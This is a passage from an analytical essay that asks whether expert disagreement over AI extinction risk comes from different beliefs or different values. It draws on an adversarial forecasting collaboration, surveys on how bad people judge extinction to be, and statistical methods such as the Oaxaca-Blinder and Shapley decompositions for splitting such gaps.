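The odds of a probability p are p / (1 − p). The score depends on both the difference between two forecasts and their ratio, so a change from 0.1% to 0.2% still counts, even though it is much smaller in percentage points than a change from 15% to 18%.

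To calculate the expected disagreement after 2030, the researchers combined Blake's and Yael's probabilities for the crux by taking the geometric mean of their odds, which gives a probability of 22.2%. The expected score is then 0.222 × 0.696 + 0.778 × 0.401, or about 0.466, compared with 0.493 now, so the crux is expected to remove about 5% of their disagreement. On this measure, Blake and Yael are the median of the 121 possible pairs of a sceptic and a concerned participant.

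In percentage points, their expected gap shrinks from 22.7 to about 21.7. Rosenberg and colleagues give 21.48, apparently because they applied the 5.35% reduction in the score to the gap in points.

If testers find the abilities, Blake's and Yael's forecasts will move further apart, because Yael's will rise much more. If the testers find nothing, which both consider more likely, Yael will be less worried and Yael's forecast will fall closer to Blake's.

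The lack of convergence is partly a matter of arithmetic. Someone who puts the chance of catastrophe at 0.1% cannot consistently see more than a 10% chance of later raising that estimate to 1% or higher, because a 10% chance of a 1% estimate already accounts for the full 0.1%. A consistent sceptic must therefore think most cruxes are unlikely to change their estimate much. Evidence that arrives by 2030 may also reveal little about the risk through 2100.

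The 5% figure applies to one question at a time. Nobody asked participants for a forecast that assumed several surprising answers at once, and the effects can't be added together because the events are related. An AI system is more likely to evade shutdown in a world where AI can also write and release better AI. Different short-term expectations could therefore explain more than 5% of the gap, but the project can't show how much more.

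Participants disagreed about what rapid economic growth would mean for existential risk, so the same growth statistics could move two people further apart. The concerned group's median forecast was a 43% chance that the world economy will grow by more than 15% in some year up to 2070, and the sceptics' was 2%. Ten of the 22 participants thought such growth would make an existential catastrophe more likely, eight thought it would make one less likely, and four expected no effect. Some reasoned that people would have to be controlling powerful AI quite well to get so much work out of it, while others thought that AI capable of so much work would be dangerous.

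These conditional forecasts were not very stable. Participants estimated the chance of catastrophe if AI caused two large disasters by 2030, the second worse than the first. The concerned group's median was 37% after ten minutes' thought, but fell to 17% after about an hour, below their usual forecast. Concerned participants mostly expected new policies to make little difference to their forecasts, yet some lowered their forecasts during the project because of political reactions to AI. With only eleven people in each group, much of the ranking of cruxes could be due to chance.

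### A longer period and a wider set of outcomes

Late in the project, a participant suggested asking about other bad outcomes and later dates. The resulting survey covered the chance that AI would cause at least one of three outcomes within a thousand years: human extinction, the loss of at least half the world's population, or a fall in average well-being to below 4 on a scale of 10. The median was 40% among the concerned and 30% among the sceptics, which makes it hard to describe one group as worried about AI and the other as unworried.

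| Outcome caused by AI | Concerned | Sceptics | Ratio | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existential catastrophe by 2100 | 20% | 0.12% | 167 | 19.9 |
| More than 60% of people die within five years, by 2100 | 32% | 1% | 32 | 31 |
| Any outcome in the wider set, by 2100 | 35% | 7.6% | 4.6 | 27.4 |
| Any outcome in the wider set, within 1,000 years | 40% | 30% | 1.3 | 10 |

The table suggests that the dispute was largely about which outcomes count and when they might happen. How much each matters depends on whether the gap between the groups is measured as a ratio or in percentage points. Counting more outcomes while keeping the 2100 deadline cuts the ratio from 167 to 4.6 but increases the difference in percentage points. Extending the period to a thousand years then reduces that difference from 27.4 points to 10.

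The two groups placed the danger at very different times. The concerned group's median was 35% for the years before 2100, 3% for the following century and 1% for the rest of the thousand years. The sceptics' medians were 7.6%, 12% and 20%. These add up to almost 40%, more than the sceptics' overall figure of 30%, because the middle answer for each period can come from a different person. The overall figure is 100% minus their median of 70% for none of these outcomes happening.

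The groups agreed that AI would probably become very capable this century. The sceptics' median probability that AI would outperform humans in more than 95% of economically relevant kinds of mental work by 2100 was 90%, and the concerned group's was 88%. But they disagreed about when AI would replace humans as the main force shaping the future. The concerned group's median date was 2045, while the sceptics' was 2450, with three sceptics answering "never".

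Sceptics gave several reasons for such a long delay. They expected some important tasks to keep needing people, as has happened with self-driving cars. They also thought robots would improve more slowly than software, and that businesses and governments would take time to adopt new systems. The median sceptic gave a 20.4% chance that powerful AI would exist by 2100 without being widely used, compared with 4% in the concerned group. The concerned group replied that AI systems would speed up AI research, and that a system without a robot body could still act by persuading, bribing or blackmailing people.

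The two groups also disagreed about what goals such systems would have. Sceptics thought that only a small share of possible goals would require everyone's death, and that systems trained on human writing would probably pick up human values. The concerned group thought that almost any ambitious goal would give a system reasons to gather resources and resist interference, and that people might die as a side effect. The disagreements about the timing and goals of future AI are both differences in belief.

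The two groups expected very different outcomes, even though their totals of 30% and 40% were similar. The median probability of AI deliberately causing extinction by 2100 was 12% among the concerned and 0.02% among the sceptics. For people misusing AI in a way that causes a severe fall in well-being, the sceptics' median was higher, at 4% compared with 2%.

Suppose Petra expects a 20% chance of extinction and a 20% chance of a severe fall in well-being, while Quinn expects 1% and 29%. Both give extinction a moral weight of 100 and the fall in well-being a weight of 10. Multiplying each probability by its weight and adding the results gives Petra a score of 0.2 × 100 + 0.2 × 10 = 22 and Quinn a score of 0.01 × 100 + 0.29 × 10 = 3.9. Their total probabilities are 40% and 30%, but Petra rates the danger more than five times as important.

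Two sceptics who both expect the worst dangers from AI after 2200 might still rank it differently. One might put it near the top out of concern for people who will live then, while the other might give those people less weight and rank present harms first.

### Which arguments each group trusted

The last explanation was that the groups had different worldviews. The sceptics tended to start from the idea that large changes usually take a long time. The concerned group more often began with what happened to other animals when humans arrived, including the extinction of large mammals on most continents. Both agreed that extraordinary claims need extraordinary evidence, but they disagreed about which claims were extraordinary. For the sceptics, it was the claim that AI would wipe out a species that has survived for hundreds of thousands of years. For the concerned group, it was the claim that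 people would survive alongside something more intelligent.

Teshi, a concerned participant, said the two groups differed in whether they assumed success or failure by default. Suppose extinction requires four things to go wrong, each with a 20% chance once the earlier ones have happened. The chance of extinction is then 0.2⁴, or 0.16%. Now suppose survival requires three things to go right, each with a 90% chance. The chance of survival is then 0.9³, or about 73%, which leaves a 27% chance of extinction. These invented numbers give results close to the two groups' medians, although no single step in either calculation looks extreme. The sceptics' summary listed many of the concerned group's reasons but omitted the default assumption, which mattered because that assumption made the reasons add up to a high probability.

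According to Rosenberg and colleagues, the concerned group was also more willing to rely on multi-step theoretical arguments, while sceptics wanted to see dangerous behaviour in real systems. One sceptic, Gus, objected to basing risk estimates on thought experiments instead of evidence. The concerned group thought past cases were a poor guide to something so new.

Each group also trusted its own kind of expert. Of the questions that would be answered by 2030, the most informative for the sceptics was whether the median superforecaster would by then put the chance of extinction at 5% or more. For the concerned group, it was whether at least three of five named AI safety researchers would have halved their estimates. The answer to that second question would not have changed the median sceptic's forecast at all.

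Learning what those five researchers think in 2030 could even push the groups further apart. Riley, a concerned participant whose estimate was 30%, would lower it to 15% if the researchers became less worried and raise it to 33.8% if they did not, an outcome Riley considered 80% likely. Claire, a sceptic, would stay at 0.0000001% either way. The expected disagreement between the two would rise by about 10%.

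Rosenberg and colleagues think participants probably treated a change of mind by people they trust as a sign of new evidence. Group loyalty could produce the same answers, and the researchers do not rule out that motives other than seeking the truth play a part.

If the worldview explanation is right, the disagreement is about probability rather than values. Trusting a long theoretical argument changes how likely someone thinks extinction is, but not how bad they think a death is compared with a stolen dollar. People can accept or reject the argument for AI risk regardless of how much they care about future generations. Evidence could still narrow the disagreement, though perhaps not for decades.

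This explanation has much weaker support than the forecasts themselves. The researchers inferred it mainly from comments and calls, and they did not measure how much participants trusted theoretical arguments on other subjects. One reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary pointed out that the concerned group might trust such arguments only about AI, which would look more like special pleading than a general outlook. Another suggested that anyone who predicts a break with the past has to offer a theory, while a sceptic can point to history.

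The second objection is persuasive because the sceptics' claim that extinction requires a long chain of events is also a theoretical argument with several steps. Researchers could test whether the groups reason differently by asking both about a dispute unrelated to AI in which theory and past experience support opposite conclusions. If the groups divided the same way, the worldview explanation would be much stronger.

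### Signs of values in the answers

Participants did not have to weigh one harm against another to answer the forecasting questions, but a few remarks suggest how values entered the discussion. One sceptic thought governments should respond the same way whether the risk of losing 60% of humanity was 1% or 25%, because both were "too damn high". Another said sceptics considered a 1% risk high.

The first of these sceptics seems to have used a threshold above which governments should act. They were not multiplying probability by severity and moral weight, since that would make the second danger 25 times as important. Where to set such a threshold is a value judgement, as in Rudner's argument. This sceptic and a concerned colleague could support the same law even if their probability estimates differed by a factor of 25.

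Sceptics were also much more likely than the concerned group to name caution about unlikely but extreme dangers as one of the best arguments for concern. That argument depends on how bad the outcome would be and works even for someone who thinks the outcome is unlikely. These answers give no reason to think the sceptics cared less about human extinction. But participants were not asked about moral weights, so nobody can say whether the two groups had the same values.

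Participants seemed to differ over whether a future run by AI would be bad. Some did not think it would necessarily be a loss if AI replaced humans as the main force in the world. One sceptic expected a vastly superintelligent AI to take power and said they would be "upset" in most situations if it did not. This person also believed that such an AI would have absorbed human values from its training, so their attitude rests partly on that belief. To find out how much it also reflects their own values, someone would have to ask whether they would still welcome an AI government that did not share human values.

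Rosenberg and colleagues acknowledge that their definition of an AI takeover may not match people's intuitions about which futures are good. For the main question, they decided in advance that if all humans chose to become digital beings, it would not count as an existential catastrophe, even though no biological humans would remain. Participants who regarded that as the end of humanity had to leave it out of their forecasts.

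## What is known about differences in values over catastrophic and everyday harm?

Psychologists have asked the public, and a small group of people devoted to preventing extinction, how bad extinction would be. The sceptics and concerned researchers who debated extinction for eight weeks never had to answer that question. The psychologists' respondents compare outcomes without judging how likely each one is, so their answers are more direct evidence of values than a ranking of risks. But the answers still depend partly on what the respondents believe about the future.

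### Is extinction far worse than losing most of humanity?

The philosopher Derek Parfit compared three outcomes: peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of the world's population, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. He expected most people to see the greater difference between the first two. He thought the difference between the last two was greater, because only extinction ends humanity's future.

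In *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019) tested Parfit's prediction using a catastrophe of unspecified cause that leaves more survivors than the one he described. Participants ranked three outcomes: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80% of people, and one that kills everyone. Those who ranked them in that order, from best to worst, then said whether the difference was greater between the first and second outcomes or between the second and third. The researchers say that people who chose the second difference find extinction "uniquely bad".

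Other participants saw a changed version. In one, the victims were zebras. In another, the catastrophe left people unable to have children but killed nobody. A third reminded participants to think about the long term and told them that humanity could recover from losing 80% of its people. The last promised a very long future without war, crime or depression, unless everyone died. The table shows how many people found extinction uniquely bad:

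| Version | British public | US public | Oxford students | People devoted to preventing extinction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 23% | 19% | 37% | 86% |
| Zebras | 44% | 35% | – | – |
| Sterility | 47% | 29% | – | – |
| Long-term reminder | 50% | 39% | – | – |
| Wonderful future | 77% | 67% | 77% | 95% |

The pattern was much the same in the British (1,251 people) and American (855 people) samples, although the effect of sterility was not quite significant in the US.

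"Uniquely bad" has a precise meaning here. If D is the badness of losing 80% of humanity and E is the badness of extinction, the step to extinction is greater when:

E − D > D, or E > 2 × D

If only deaths mattered, extinction would be 1.25 times as bad as losing 80% of humanity (100 / 80). With 8 billion people alive, E exceeds 2 × D only if a person counts the lost future as worse than another 4.8 billion deaths. Someone who thinks extinction is three times as bad as losing 80% of humanity gives the same answer to the question as someone who thinks it is a million times as bad.

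The plain version also mixes values with beliefs. A person who cares deeply about future generations might doubt that civilization would recover from losing 80% of its people. For that person, both catastrophes destroy the future, so the step from nobody dying to 80% dying is greater. Telling participants that the future would be wonderful more than tripled the British share, probably without changing anyone's values. This gave participants new facts to assume, so in the simple model it mostly affects severity.

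Schubert and colleagues think people who read the plain version concentrate on the victims and forget the long term. The effect of the reminder supports this. The zebra result supports it less strongly, because people may value zebras more as a species than as individuals.

An earlier survey of 183 Americans by the same team also suggests that beliefs about the future strongly affect how bad people think human extinction would be. Of the respondents, 78% called extinction bad, and those who expected a better future judged it to be worse (a correlation of 0.51). The correlation was much weaker (0.22) for the moral view that the world improves when a new happy person comes into existence. Cause and effect are unclear, though, since people who are fond of humanity may also be optimistic about it.

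In the plain version, 24 of the 28 people devoted to preventing extinction found it uniquely bad, a share 62 percentage points higher than among the British public. The difference shrank to 18 points when both groups read about a wonderful future. Much of the apparent gap in values may therefore come from what each group assumes about the future, or whether they think about it at all. But 23% of the British participants still did not find extinction uniquely bad after reading about that future, and many of them may give little weight to people who don't exist yet.

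We can't learn much about AI safety researchers from this comparison. Schubert and colleagues recruited the devoted group through an effective altruism newsletter and social media, and kept only those who named existential risk as their most important cause. Many had probably already read Parfit's argument. They may have taken up the cause because of their view of extinction, or adopted that view afterward.

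### Does thinking extinction is bad make it a priority?

People can think human extinction would be terrible and still give something else higher priority. In *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction*, Coleman, Caviola and colleagues (2026) asked people separately how bad extinction would be, how likely it is and how much priority it deserves. In two American surveys and one Chinese survey, 66% to 70% of respondents said human extinction within about a century would be bad. Most of the rest said it would be neither good nor bad.

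When Americans ranked eight goals for society, preventing extinction came sixth, below health care, poverty, education, homelessness, and law and order. In another survey, 63% agreed that reducing the risk of extinction should be the very highest priority of governments and society, but the question didn't mention any competing goals.

The respondents' median estimate of the chance of extinction in the next century was 5% in the US and 15% in China, so they did not think it was especially unlikely. Coleman and colleagues also asked how likely extinction would have to be to deserve top priority, and the median answers were 30% in the US and 40% in China.

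This required likelihood may partly reflect values, because people who care more about extinction should act at a lower probability, but it also depends on how urgent they think health care is and whether they believe governments can reduce the risk. It also doesn't fit the idea that people multiply the probability of a disaster by the number of deaths. Suppose Rosa counts every death equally and would make saving a city of one million people the top priority only if its destruction were otherwise certain. Extinction would kill about 8,000 times as many people, so she should give it top priority at a probability of 1 in 8,000, or 0.0125%.

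In an experiment with 1,000 Americans, half of the participants thought about such a city first. Their median required likelihood for extinction was 9.5%, compared with 20% in the control group, but this was still 760 times Rosa's figure. The two groups' priorities barely differed. On a scale from −3 (strongly favour a current issue such as health care) to +3 (strongly favour preventing extinction), the group that thought about the city averaged 0.64 and the control group 0.54.

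Coleman and colleagues suggest that people's priorities may be relatively fixed. The experiment is weak evidence for that, because thinking about the city reduced the share of people who considered extinction too unlikely to be the top priority by only about 12 percentage points. If 12% of the participants had moved two points towards extinction, the average would have risen by about 0.25, and the published figures don't rule out a rise of that size. In a later study, which asked the questions in a different order, the control group averaged −0.68 on almost the same question. The change in order may have affected the answers more than the experiment did.

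That later study tested a short lesson in multiplying an event's probability by its consequences. The lesson did not change people's priorities, but the median estimate of the chance of extinction was 5% among those who took it and 12% among those who didn't. Learning this method shouldn't make extinction seem less likely. Perhaps people had been giving extinction a higher probability because it would be so bad, until the lesson led them to judge how likely it is separately from how bad it would be, though the study did not test this.

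Respondents cared about more than the people alive today. Their strongest reasons for calling extinction bad included the pain of those who would die, the loss of human progress, and a duty to protect future generations. Coleman and colleagues acknowledge that they did not rigorously measure how much more weight people give to those already alive.

### The moral views of AI safety researchers

There is little direct evidence about the values of AI safety researchers. In 2024, the company AE Studio surveyed about 125 alignment researchers, who try to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend, and about 250 effective altruists who do other work. *Key takeaways from our EA and alignment research surveys* reports their scores on three moral scales: compassion, which includes fairness and care for the vulnerable; liberty, which includes personal freedom and limits on government; and traditionalism,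 which includes respect for authority and custom.

Effective altruists and alignment researchers both scored high on compassion and low on traditionalism. Effective altruists scored higher on compassion and lower on liberty than alignment researchers did. These results don't support the idea that safety researchers don't care about vulnerable people. But compassion is easy to endorse when people don't have to weigh it against anything else. Someone with a high score could still think that preventing extinction matters far more than preventing discrimination.

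AE Studio recruited almost all respondents through posts on two online forums, LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum, and offered to give $40 to charity for each eligible response. Safety researchers who don't read those forums may have different views. In *Key takeaways from our alignment research survey*, Berg, Rosenblatt and Pop (2024) report that most of the alignment researchers were under 30 and 84% were male, and they describe the project as exploratory. The surveys did not sample AI ethics researchers, so the scores cannot be used to compare their values with those of safety researchers.

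Only the effective altruists were asked about longtermism, the view that improving the distant future should be a leading moral priority. These questions were the closest to the dispute about future generations. About 30% thought their movement's shift towards longtermist causes was positive, and 35% did not. About 25% thought such causes should be the movement's main focus, and 45% did not.

In the comments under *Key takeaways from our EA and alignment research surveys*, a researcher with data from larger surveys of effective altruists disputed the claim that they are "lukewarm" about longtermism. In those surveys, the people most involved in effective altruism gave AI risk and biological risks the highest priority. Respondents split into two camps over whether effects on the very long-term future are the most important consideration in doing good. AE Studio changed its headline to say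 that effective altruists are "not collectively aligned" about longtermism.

The same critic warned that the camps might disagree more about which kinds of evidence to trust than about longtermism. The organisers of the 2023 debates between sceptics and concerned researchers had suggested a similar reason for the two groups' disagreement about probability. A preference for "longtermist causes" is therefore poor evidence of how much weight someone gives to future people.

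AE Studio also found that both groups were unusually willing to wait for a larger sum of money. That shows patience about their own rewards, which is different from concern for people who will live in a thousand years.

### What each side says it values

Bostrom's *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013) makes a well-known case for prioritizing the prevention of extinction. Schubert and colleagues quote its estimate that at least 10¹⁶ people could live in the future, with lives that might be considerably better than the average life today. That is more than a million future people for every person now alive. Even if each future life counted for only a millionth as much as a present one, including them would more than double the badness of extinction.

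The figure of 10¹⁶ is an estimate of how much would be lost, and someone who shares all of Bostrom's values could think it far too high. The value claim is that it is good for more happy people to exist. The 183 Americans in Schubert's survey were close to neutral on that claim, averaging 4.45 on a scale from 1 to 7.

A person can rank extinction as the worst risk without caring about future generations, because it would also kill everyone alive today. In the forecasting tournament, the median probability of extinction from AI by 2100 was 0.38% among superforecasters and 3% among AI experts. With 8 billion people alive, those probabilities imply about 30 million and 240 million expected deaths. Such a person might consider either number large enough to outrank most everyday harms.

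Gebru and Torres argue in *The TESCREAL Bundle* (2024) that the ideals behind the race to build AGI descend from eugenics, the movement to "improve" humanity by controlling who has children. They say that discriminatory attitudes remain widespread among people who want to build AGI, that the resulting systems harm marginalized groups and centralize power, and that talk of "safety" helps the builders evade accountability. These claims are mostly factual, but they also rely on two value judgments, that harm to people who already face discrimination deserves particular attention and that those who cause harm should answer for it.

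Lazar and Nelson (2023), in *AI safety on whose terms?*, criticise a purely technical approach to AI safety. They note that big AI companies were reportedly investing in safety research while cutting the teams that dealt with harms from existing systems. They want a "sociotechnical" approach that studies AI together with the people and institutions around it. Their claim that only this approach can limit AI's current and potential dangers is about what works, and someone who puts preventing extinction first could accept it. The title also raises the question of who should decide what counts as safe, which is a question of values.

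Sorting individual claims from these and similar texts shows how often a dispute about priorities rests on facts:

| Claim | Source | What it is mainly about |
|---|---|---|
| At least 10¹⁶ people could live in the future | Bostrom | Severity |
| More happy lives make the world better | Bostrom's argument | Moral weight |
| Advanced technology will either destroy humanity or greatly improve its well-being | Bostrom's argument | Probability |
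| Systems built in pursuit of AGI harm marginalized groups | Gebru and Torres | Probability and severity |
| Researchers can develop safety protocols for systems with defined tasks | Gebru and Torres | Tractability |
| Only a sociotechnical approach can limit AI's dangers | Lazar and Nelson | Tractability |

Tech Policy Press' *From Doomsday to Due Diligence* says that AI safety should keep "low-probability catastrophes" in view while giving prominence to risks that people can already measure and reduce. Calling catastrophes "low-probability" is a forecast, and saying that people can already reduce other risks is a judgement about tractability. Those two beliefs could lead to the advice without any difference in moral weights. Someone who shared its values but thought catastrophe likely could still reject it.

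*Research Agenda for Sociotechnical Approaches to AI Safety* finds that the two sides have different priorities but want many of the same outcomes. People who agree on goals can still disagree about how much each goal is worth. *What Is AI Safety?* urges people to judge every effort against AI harm on its merits. Both sides could accept that principle and still disagree about how much merit there is in protecting people not yet born.

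### What "near-term" and "long-term" conceal

People often describe the two sides as concerned with near-term and long-term issues. Prunkl and Whittlestone (2020), in *Beyond Near- and Long-Term*, argue that these labels combine four different questions:

- Capabilities: does the problem come from today's AI or from much more advanced systems?
- Impacts: will the effects come soon or far in the future?
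- Certainty: how well do people understand the problem?
- Extremity: how large could the harm be?

Someone who cares about future people may still choose to work on present technology. Biased software now in use, for example, might entrench inequality for generations, so that concern could be a reason to study a problem that others call near-term.

Prunkl and Whittlestone separate two moral disagreements from the factual ones. People disagree about whether they owe more to those alive today than to those who will live later, and about whether to help the worst off first. Someone who puts the worst off first would probably work on social justice no matter how certain or extreme other dangers seemed. The factual disagreements include how fast AI will advance, how much harm the loss of privacy will do, and whether anyone can usefully prepare for much more advanced systems.

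Prunkl and Whittlestone give an example of how the labels mislead people. In 2016, the AI researcher Oren Etzioni argued against Bostrom's warnings about superhuman AI by citing a survey in which experts did not expect it soon. Allan Dafoe and Stuart Russell replied that Bostrom's argument did not depend on superhuman AI arriving soon. Prunkl and Whittlestone think the real disagreement was about how important and tractable it was to work on the danger now, in which case a better forecast of the arrival date would not have settled it.

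### Can weights express fairness and rights?

The simple model can represent priority for the worst off. A wrongful refusal of benefits is more severe for a poor family that loses its home than for a rich one that is only inconvenienced. Someone who thinks exactly the same loss is worse for the poorer of two families is giving that family more moral weight. A researcher can represent this by listing harms to poor people separately and letting respondents give them, say, three times the weight.

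Concern about how harm is spread across groups is harder to represent. Two systems might each process 100,000 applications for benefits, 10,000 of them from members of a minority. System A wrongly refuses 1% of each group, or 1,000 people in total. System B wrongly refuses 900 people, all from the minority. A is worse by number of wrongful refusals, but many people would object more strongly to B.

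A defender of the model can reply that fairness is a separate criterion with its own weight. System B's error rate is 9% for the minority and zero for everyone else, a gap of nine percentage points. If each point of the gap counts as much as 20 refusals, B scores 900 + 9 × 20 = 1,080 and A still scores 1,000. A now ranks better than B, which matches the objection, and anyone who disagrees with the weight can propose a different one.

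This reply works for people who would trade some fairness for fewer errors, but it can misrepresent those who care most about discrimination. Suppose Samir counts each point of the gap as 1,000 refusals. Changing System B to also wrongly refuse 900 members of the majority would raise the majority's error rate to 1% and shrink the gap by a point. The formula adds 900 for the new refusals and subtracts 1,000 for the smaller gap, so it treats the change as an improvement. Samir would probably be appalled, because he wants the system to stop wronging the minority, and wronging other people as well does not help.

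Rights create a different problem when a person refuses to trade them off against other harms. If Tara thinks that no amount of stolen money is as bad as one instance of torture, torture must weigh more than n stolen dollars for every number n, which no finite weight can satisfy. She can instead rank outcomes in lexical order, comparing the amount of torture first and the amount of stolen money only when there is a tie.

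People who put catastrophe first can reason in the same way. Coleman and colleagues mention a lexical precautionary principle as an alternative to multiplying the probability of extinction by its badness. A strict version would put any reduction in extinction risk, however tiny, ahead of all everyday benefits. Giving rights strict priority has the same drawback, since a one-in-a-billion chance of torture would outweigh the certain loss of everyone's savings.

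Many people who believe in rights allow exceptions when respecting a right would lead to enormous harm. Tara, for example, might refuse to permit torture to save ten people but permit it to save a million. A single weight can express that view. If she counts one act of torture as equal to 1,000 deaths, she will permit it only to save more than 1,000 people. A survey could estimate her weight by asking how many lives must be at stake before she would permit torture.

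Rights can also limit what a person or government may do, regardless of what happens elsewhere. Suppose the police could use an AI system to frame one innocent person, and doing so would prevent two wrongful convictions in another city. If a wrongful conviction is a harm with a very large weight, they should frame the person, because two wrongful convictions are worse than one. Someone who thinks the police must never frame an innocent person would disagree. Giving wrongful convictions a higher weight would not resolve the disagreement, since the weight applies equally to all three.

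Accountability for past harm doesn't fit a ranking of future risks. If an automated system wrongly refused people benefits last year, nobody can now prevent those refusals, but the victims may still be owed compensation and an explanation. A researcher could count the victims' continuing debt or eviction as a future harm, but the duty to repair the wrong would remain even if they had since recovered financially.

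A person may also object to who chooses the weights. Members of a community that has suffered from a biased system might think they should help decide what counts as harm and what to do about it. Adding "participation" as a criterion would not meet this objection if researchers still decided how much weight to give it. The community could reject the resulting ranking even if it would have chosen the same one itself.

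## How can the gap be divided between beliefs and values?

Someone who refuses to trade rights against money has no finite weight to put into a calculation. For most other people, simple arithmetic can divide a disagreement about priorities into parts. The hypothetical X and Y, for example, give a catastrophe scores that differ tenfold. In one explanation of that gap, X gives the catastrophe a 4% chance and a moral weight of 125, while Y gives it 1% and 50. X's probability is four times Y's, and X's weight is 2.5 times Y's. These differences multiply to give the whole gap (4 × 2.5 = 10), but it isn't obvious how much of it to attribute to each.

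### Turning factors into shares

Logarithms help because they turn multiplication into addition. The base-10 logarithm of a number is the power of 10 that equals that number, so the log of 10 is 1 and the log of 1,000 is 3. The log of 4 is about 0.6 and the log of 2.5 is about 0.4, so probability explains about 60% of the gap between X and Y, and moral weight explains about 40%.

The same method works for any priority ratio that follows the simple model. Dividing the catastrophe's probability, severity and weight by those of the everyday harm gives three ratios, and:

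log(priority ratio) = log(probability ratio) + log(severity ratio) + log(weight ratio)

Subtracting one person's equation from another's leaves three differences that add up to the whole gap. The differences in probability and severity make up the belief gap, and the difference in weight is the value gap. The shares are the same whichever person the calculation starts from.

To compare two groups, a researcher should average the logs of the answers within each group. This is the same as using the geometric mean, which for answers of 1% and 4% is 2%. One extreme answer can have a large effect. If one of eleven people says one in a billion instead of one in a thousand, the group's geometric mean falls by a factor of 3.5. Zero has no logarithm, so the researcher has to report answers of zero separately or ask for a small number instead.

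The method depends on people reporting their probabilities accurately. If X believes the chance is 2% but says 4% out of caution, and X's overall priority stays the same, probability accounts for 30% of the gap instead of 60%. The method also assumes that people multiply the probability of an outcome by the weight they give it. The sceptic Hadshar quotes, who wanted the same policy response to a 1% and a 25% chance of mass death, may not do this. If that person says 1%, a colleague says 25%, and both give the danger the same priority, the formula would imply that the sceptic gives those deaths 25 times as much weight as the colleague does.

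### What the published medians imply

In the forecasting tournament, the median probability of extinction by 2100 was 3% among AI experts and 0.38% among superforecasters, according to Hadshar. In the later adversarial collaboration, the two groups' medians for an existential catastrophe were 20% and 0.12%. If everyone regards the everyday harm as certain, its probability cancels out, and the probability ratios differ between groups by a factor of 7.9 in the tournament and 167 in the collaboration.

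To turn these factors into shares, we also need to know how far apart the groups' priority ratios are. Neither project asked for them, so the gaps in the second column are invented:

| Source of the forecasts | Gap in priority ratios (invented) | Gap in probabilities | Share explained by probability | Factor left for severity and weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tournament | 1,000 | 7.9 | 30% | 127 |
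| Tournament | 100 | 7.9 | 45% | 13 |
| Adversarial collaboration | 1,000 | 167 | 74% | 6 |
| Adversarial collaboration | 100 | 167 | 111% | 0.6 |

The first share, for example, is log(7.9) / log(1,000) = 0.9 / 3, or 30%. A share of 111% means that the other factors narrow the gap. The concerned group's higher probability alone would make its priority ratio 167 times the sceptics'. If the real gap is only 100-fold, the concerned group must give the catastrophe about 0.6 times as much severity or weight as the sceptics do.

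Percentages are hard to interpret when the total gap is small and meaningless when it is zero. It is clearer to say that probability contributes a factor of 167 and everything else a factor of 0.6.

The share of the gap that beliefs explain depends as much on the choice of event as on the choice of people. For extinction by 2030, the tournament medians differ by a factor of 200, which would explain 77% of a thousandfold gap instead of 30%. For the wider set of bad outcomes over a thousand years, the medians in the adversarial collaboration were 40% and 30%, which would explain only 4% of such a gap.

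Differences in severity could also account for most of the gap. Suppose two people both count future lives in full, but one thinks extinction would prevent 10¹⁶ lives and the other 10¹⁰. Their severity estimates differ by a factor of a million. If their probabilities also differed by the tournament's factor of 7.9 and they agreed on moral weights, probability would account for only 13% of the gap, even though the whole gap would come from beliefs.

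The three parts calculated from medians also may not add up to the gap between the groups' median priority ratios, because the person with the median probability may not be the person with the median weight. The table shows how much the answer depends on the missing total, but it does not estimate the real shares.

### When one harm has several parts

A catastrophe usually does several kinds of harm, and the simple model adds them before multiplying by probability. The log method can still separate probability from this sum, but it can't neatly split the sum into severity and weight.

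Erik, from the specimen questionnaire, expects a biological attack to kill 5 million people and do $5 trillion in economic damage, and he counts each death as $5 million. Uma expects the same economic damage but only 1 million deaths, and counts each as $1 million. The possible combinations give these totals:

| | 1 million deaths | 5 million deaths |
|---|---|---|
| $1 million per death | $6 trillion (Uma) | $10 trillion |
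| $5 million per death | $10 trillion | $30 trillion (Erik) |

Uma's total rises by $4 trillion if she adopts only Erik's death toll, and by the same amount if she adopts only his value for a death. If she adopts both, it rises by $24 trillion. The remaining $16 trillion comes from the interaction between the two changes, since the extra deaths are also valued more highly.

Demographers and economists have long dealt with such interactions. Oaxaca and Sierminska (2025), in *Oaxaca-Blinder meets Kitagawa*, trace the two traditions. In 1955 the sociologist Evelyn Kitagawa published a way to divide a difference between two populations' death rates. One population may have a higher death rate because its members are older, or because people of the same age die more often. In 1973 Ronald Oaxaca and Alan Blinder separately developed a similar method for wages, using regression to estimate how much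 pay rises with characteristics such as experience. Many researchers now call the method the Kitagawa–Oaxaca–Blinder decomposition, although Oaxaca and Sierminska show that Kitagawa's version is a special case.

These methods treat the interaction differently. *Decomposition scheme matters more than you may think* (2021) shows that the original Oaxaca–Blinder scheme assigns all of it to one factor or the other. For Erik and Uma, severity would explain either $4 trillion of the $24 trillion gap (17%) or $20 trillion (83%). One of Kitagawa's versions reports the interaction separately. Another uses the average of the two groups, which here assigns $12 trillion each to severity and weight.

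The Shapley decomposition extends this averaging to any number of factors. The researcher changes the factors one at a time, in every possible order (six orders for three factors), and averages each factor's effect across those orders. *ICT Capital-Skill Complementarity and Wage Inequality* (2019) uses this method to explain changes in the pay gap between skilled and unskilled workers, because the results would otherwise depend on the order.

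If overall concern about a risk is modeled as a regression instead of a product, the Oaxaca–Blinder method estimates how concerned one group would be if it kept its own formula but had the other group's ratings. The earlier swap between experts and the public in Brauner's German survey was a calculation of this kind. With the experts' formula, the difference in ratings explains all 16 points of the gap in average verdicts. With the public's formula, it explains 20 points, and the difference in formulas reduces the gap by four. Both calculations lead to the same conclusion here, but they may not in other cases.

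*Do covariates explain why these groups differ?* (Quintero, Shreekumar and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which the result depends on which group's data are used. Among intensive-care patients with a moderately raised heart rate, men died 3.5 percentage points more often than women. Based on the relationship between patients' condition and death among women, men's condition at admission raised their death rate by 2.1 points. Based on the relationship among men, it lowered the rate by 0.7 points, although this figure was not statistically distinguishable from zero.

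A Shapley average of the two results would be 0.7 points, which hides the conflict. Quintero and colleagues therefore advise researchers always to report both directions. They tested 139 subsets of the patient data. With ordinary linear regression, changing the reference group reversed the sign of at least one part in 27 subsets, but only two of these reversals were significant at the 5% level. With a more complex model, it did so in 76 subsets, and only 19 of the reversals were significant.

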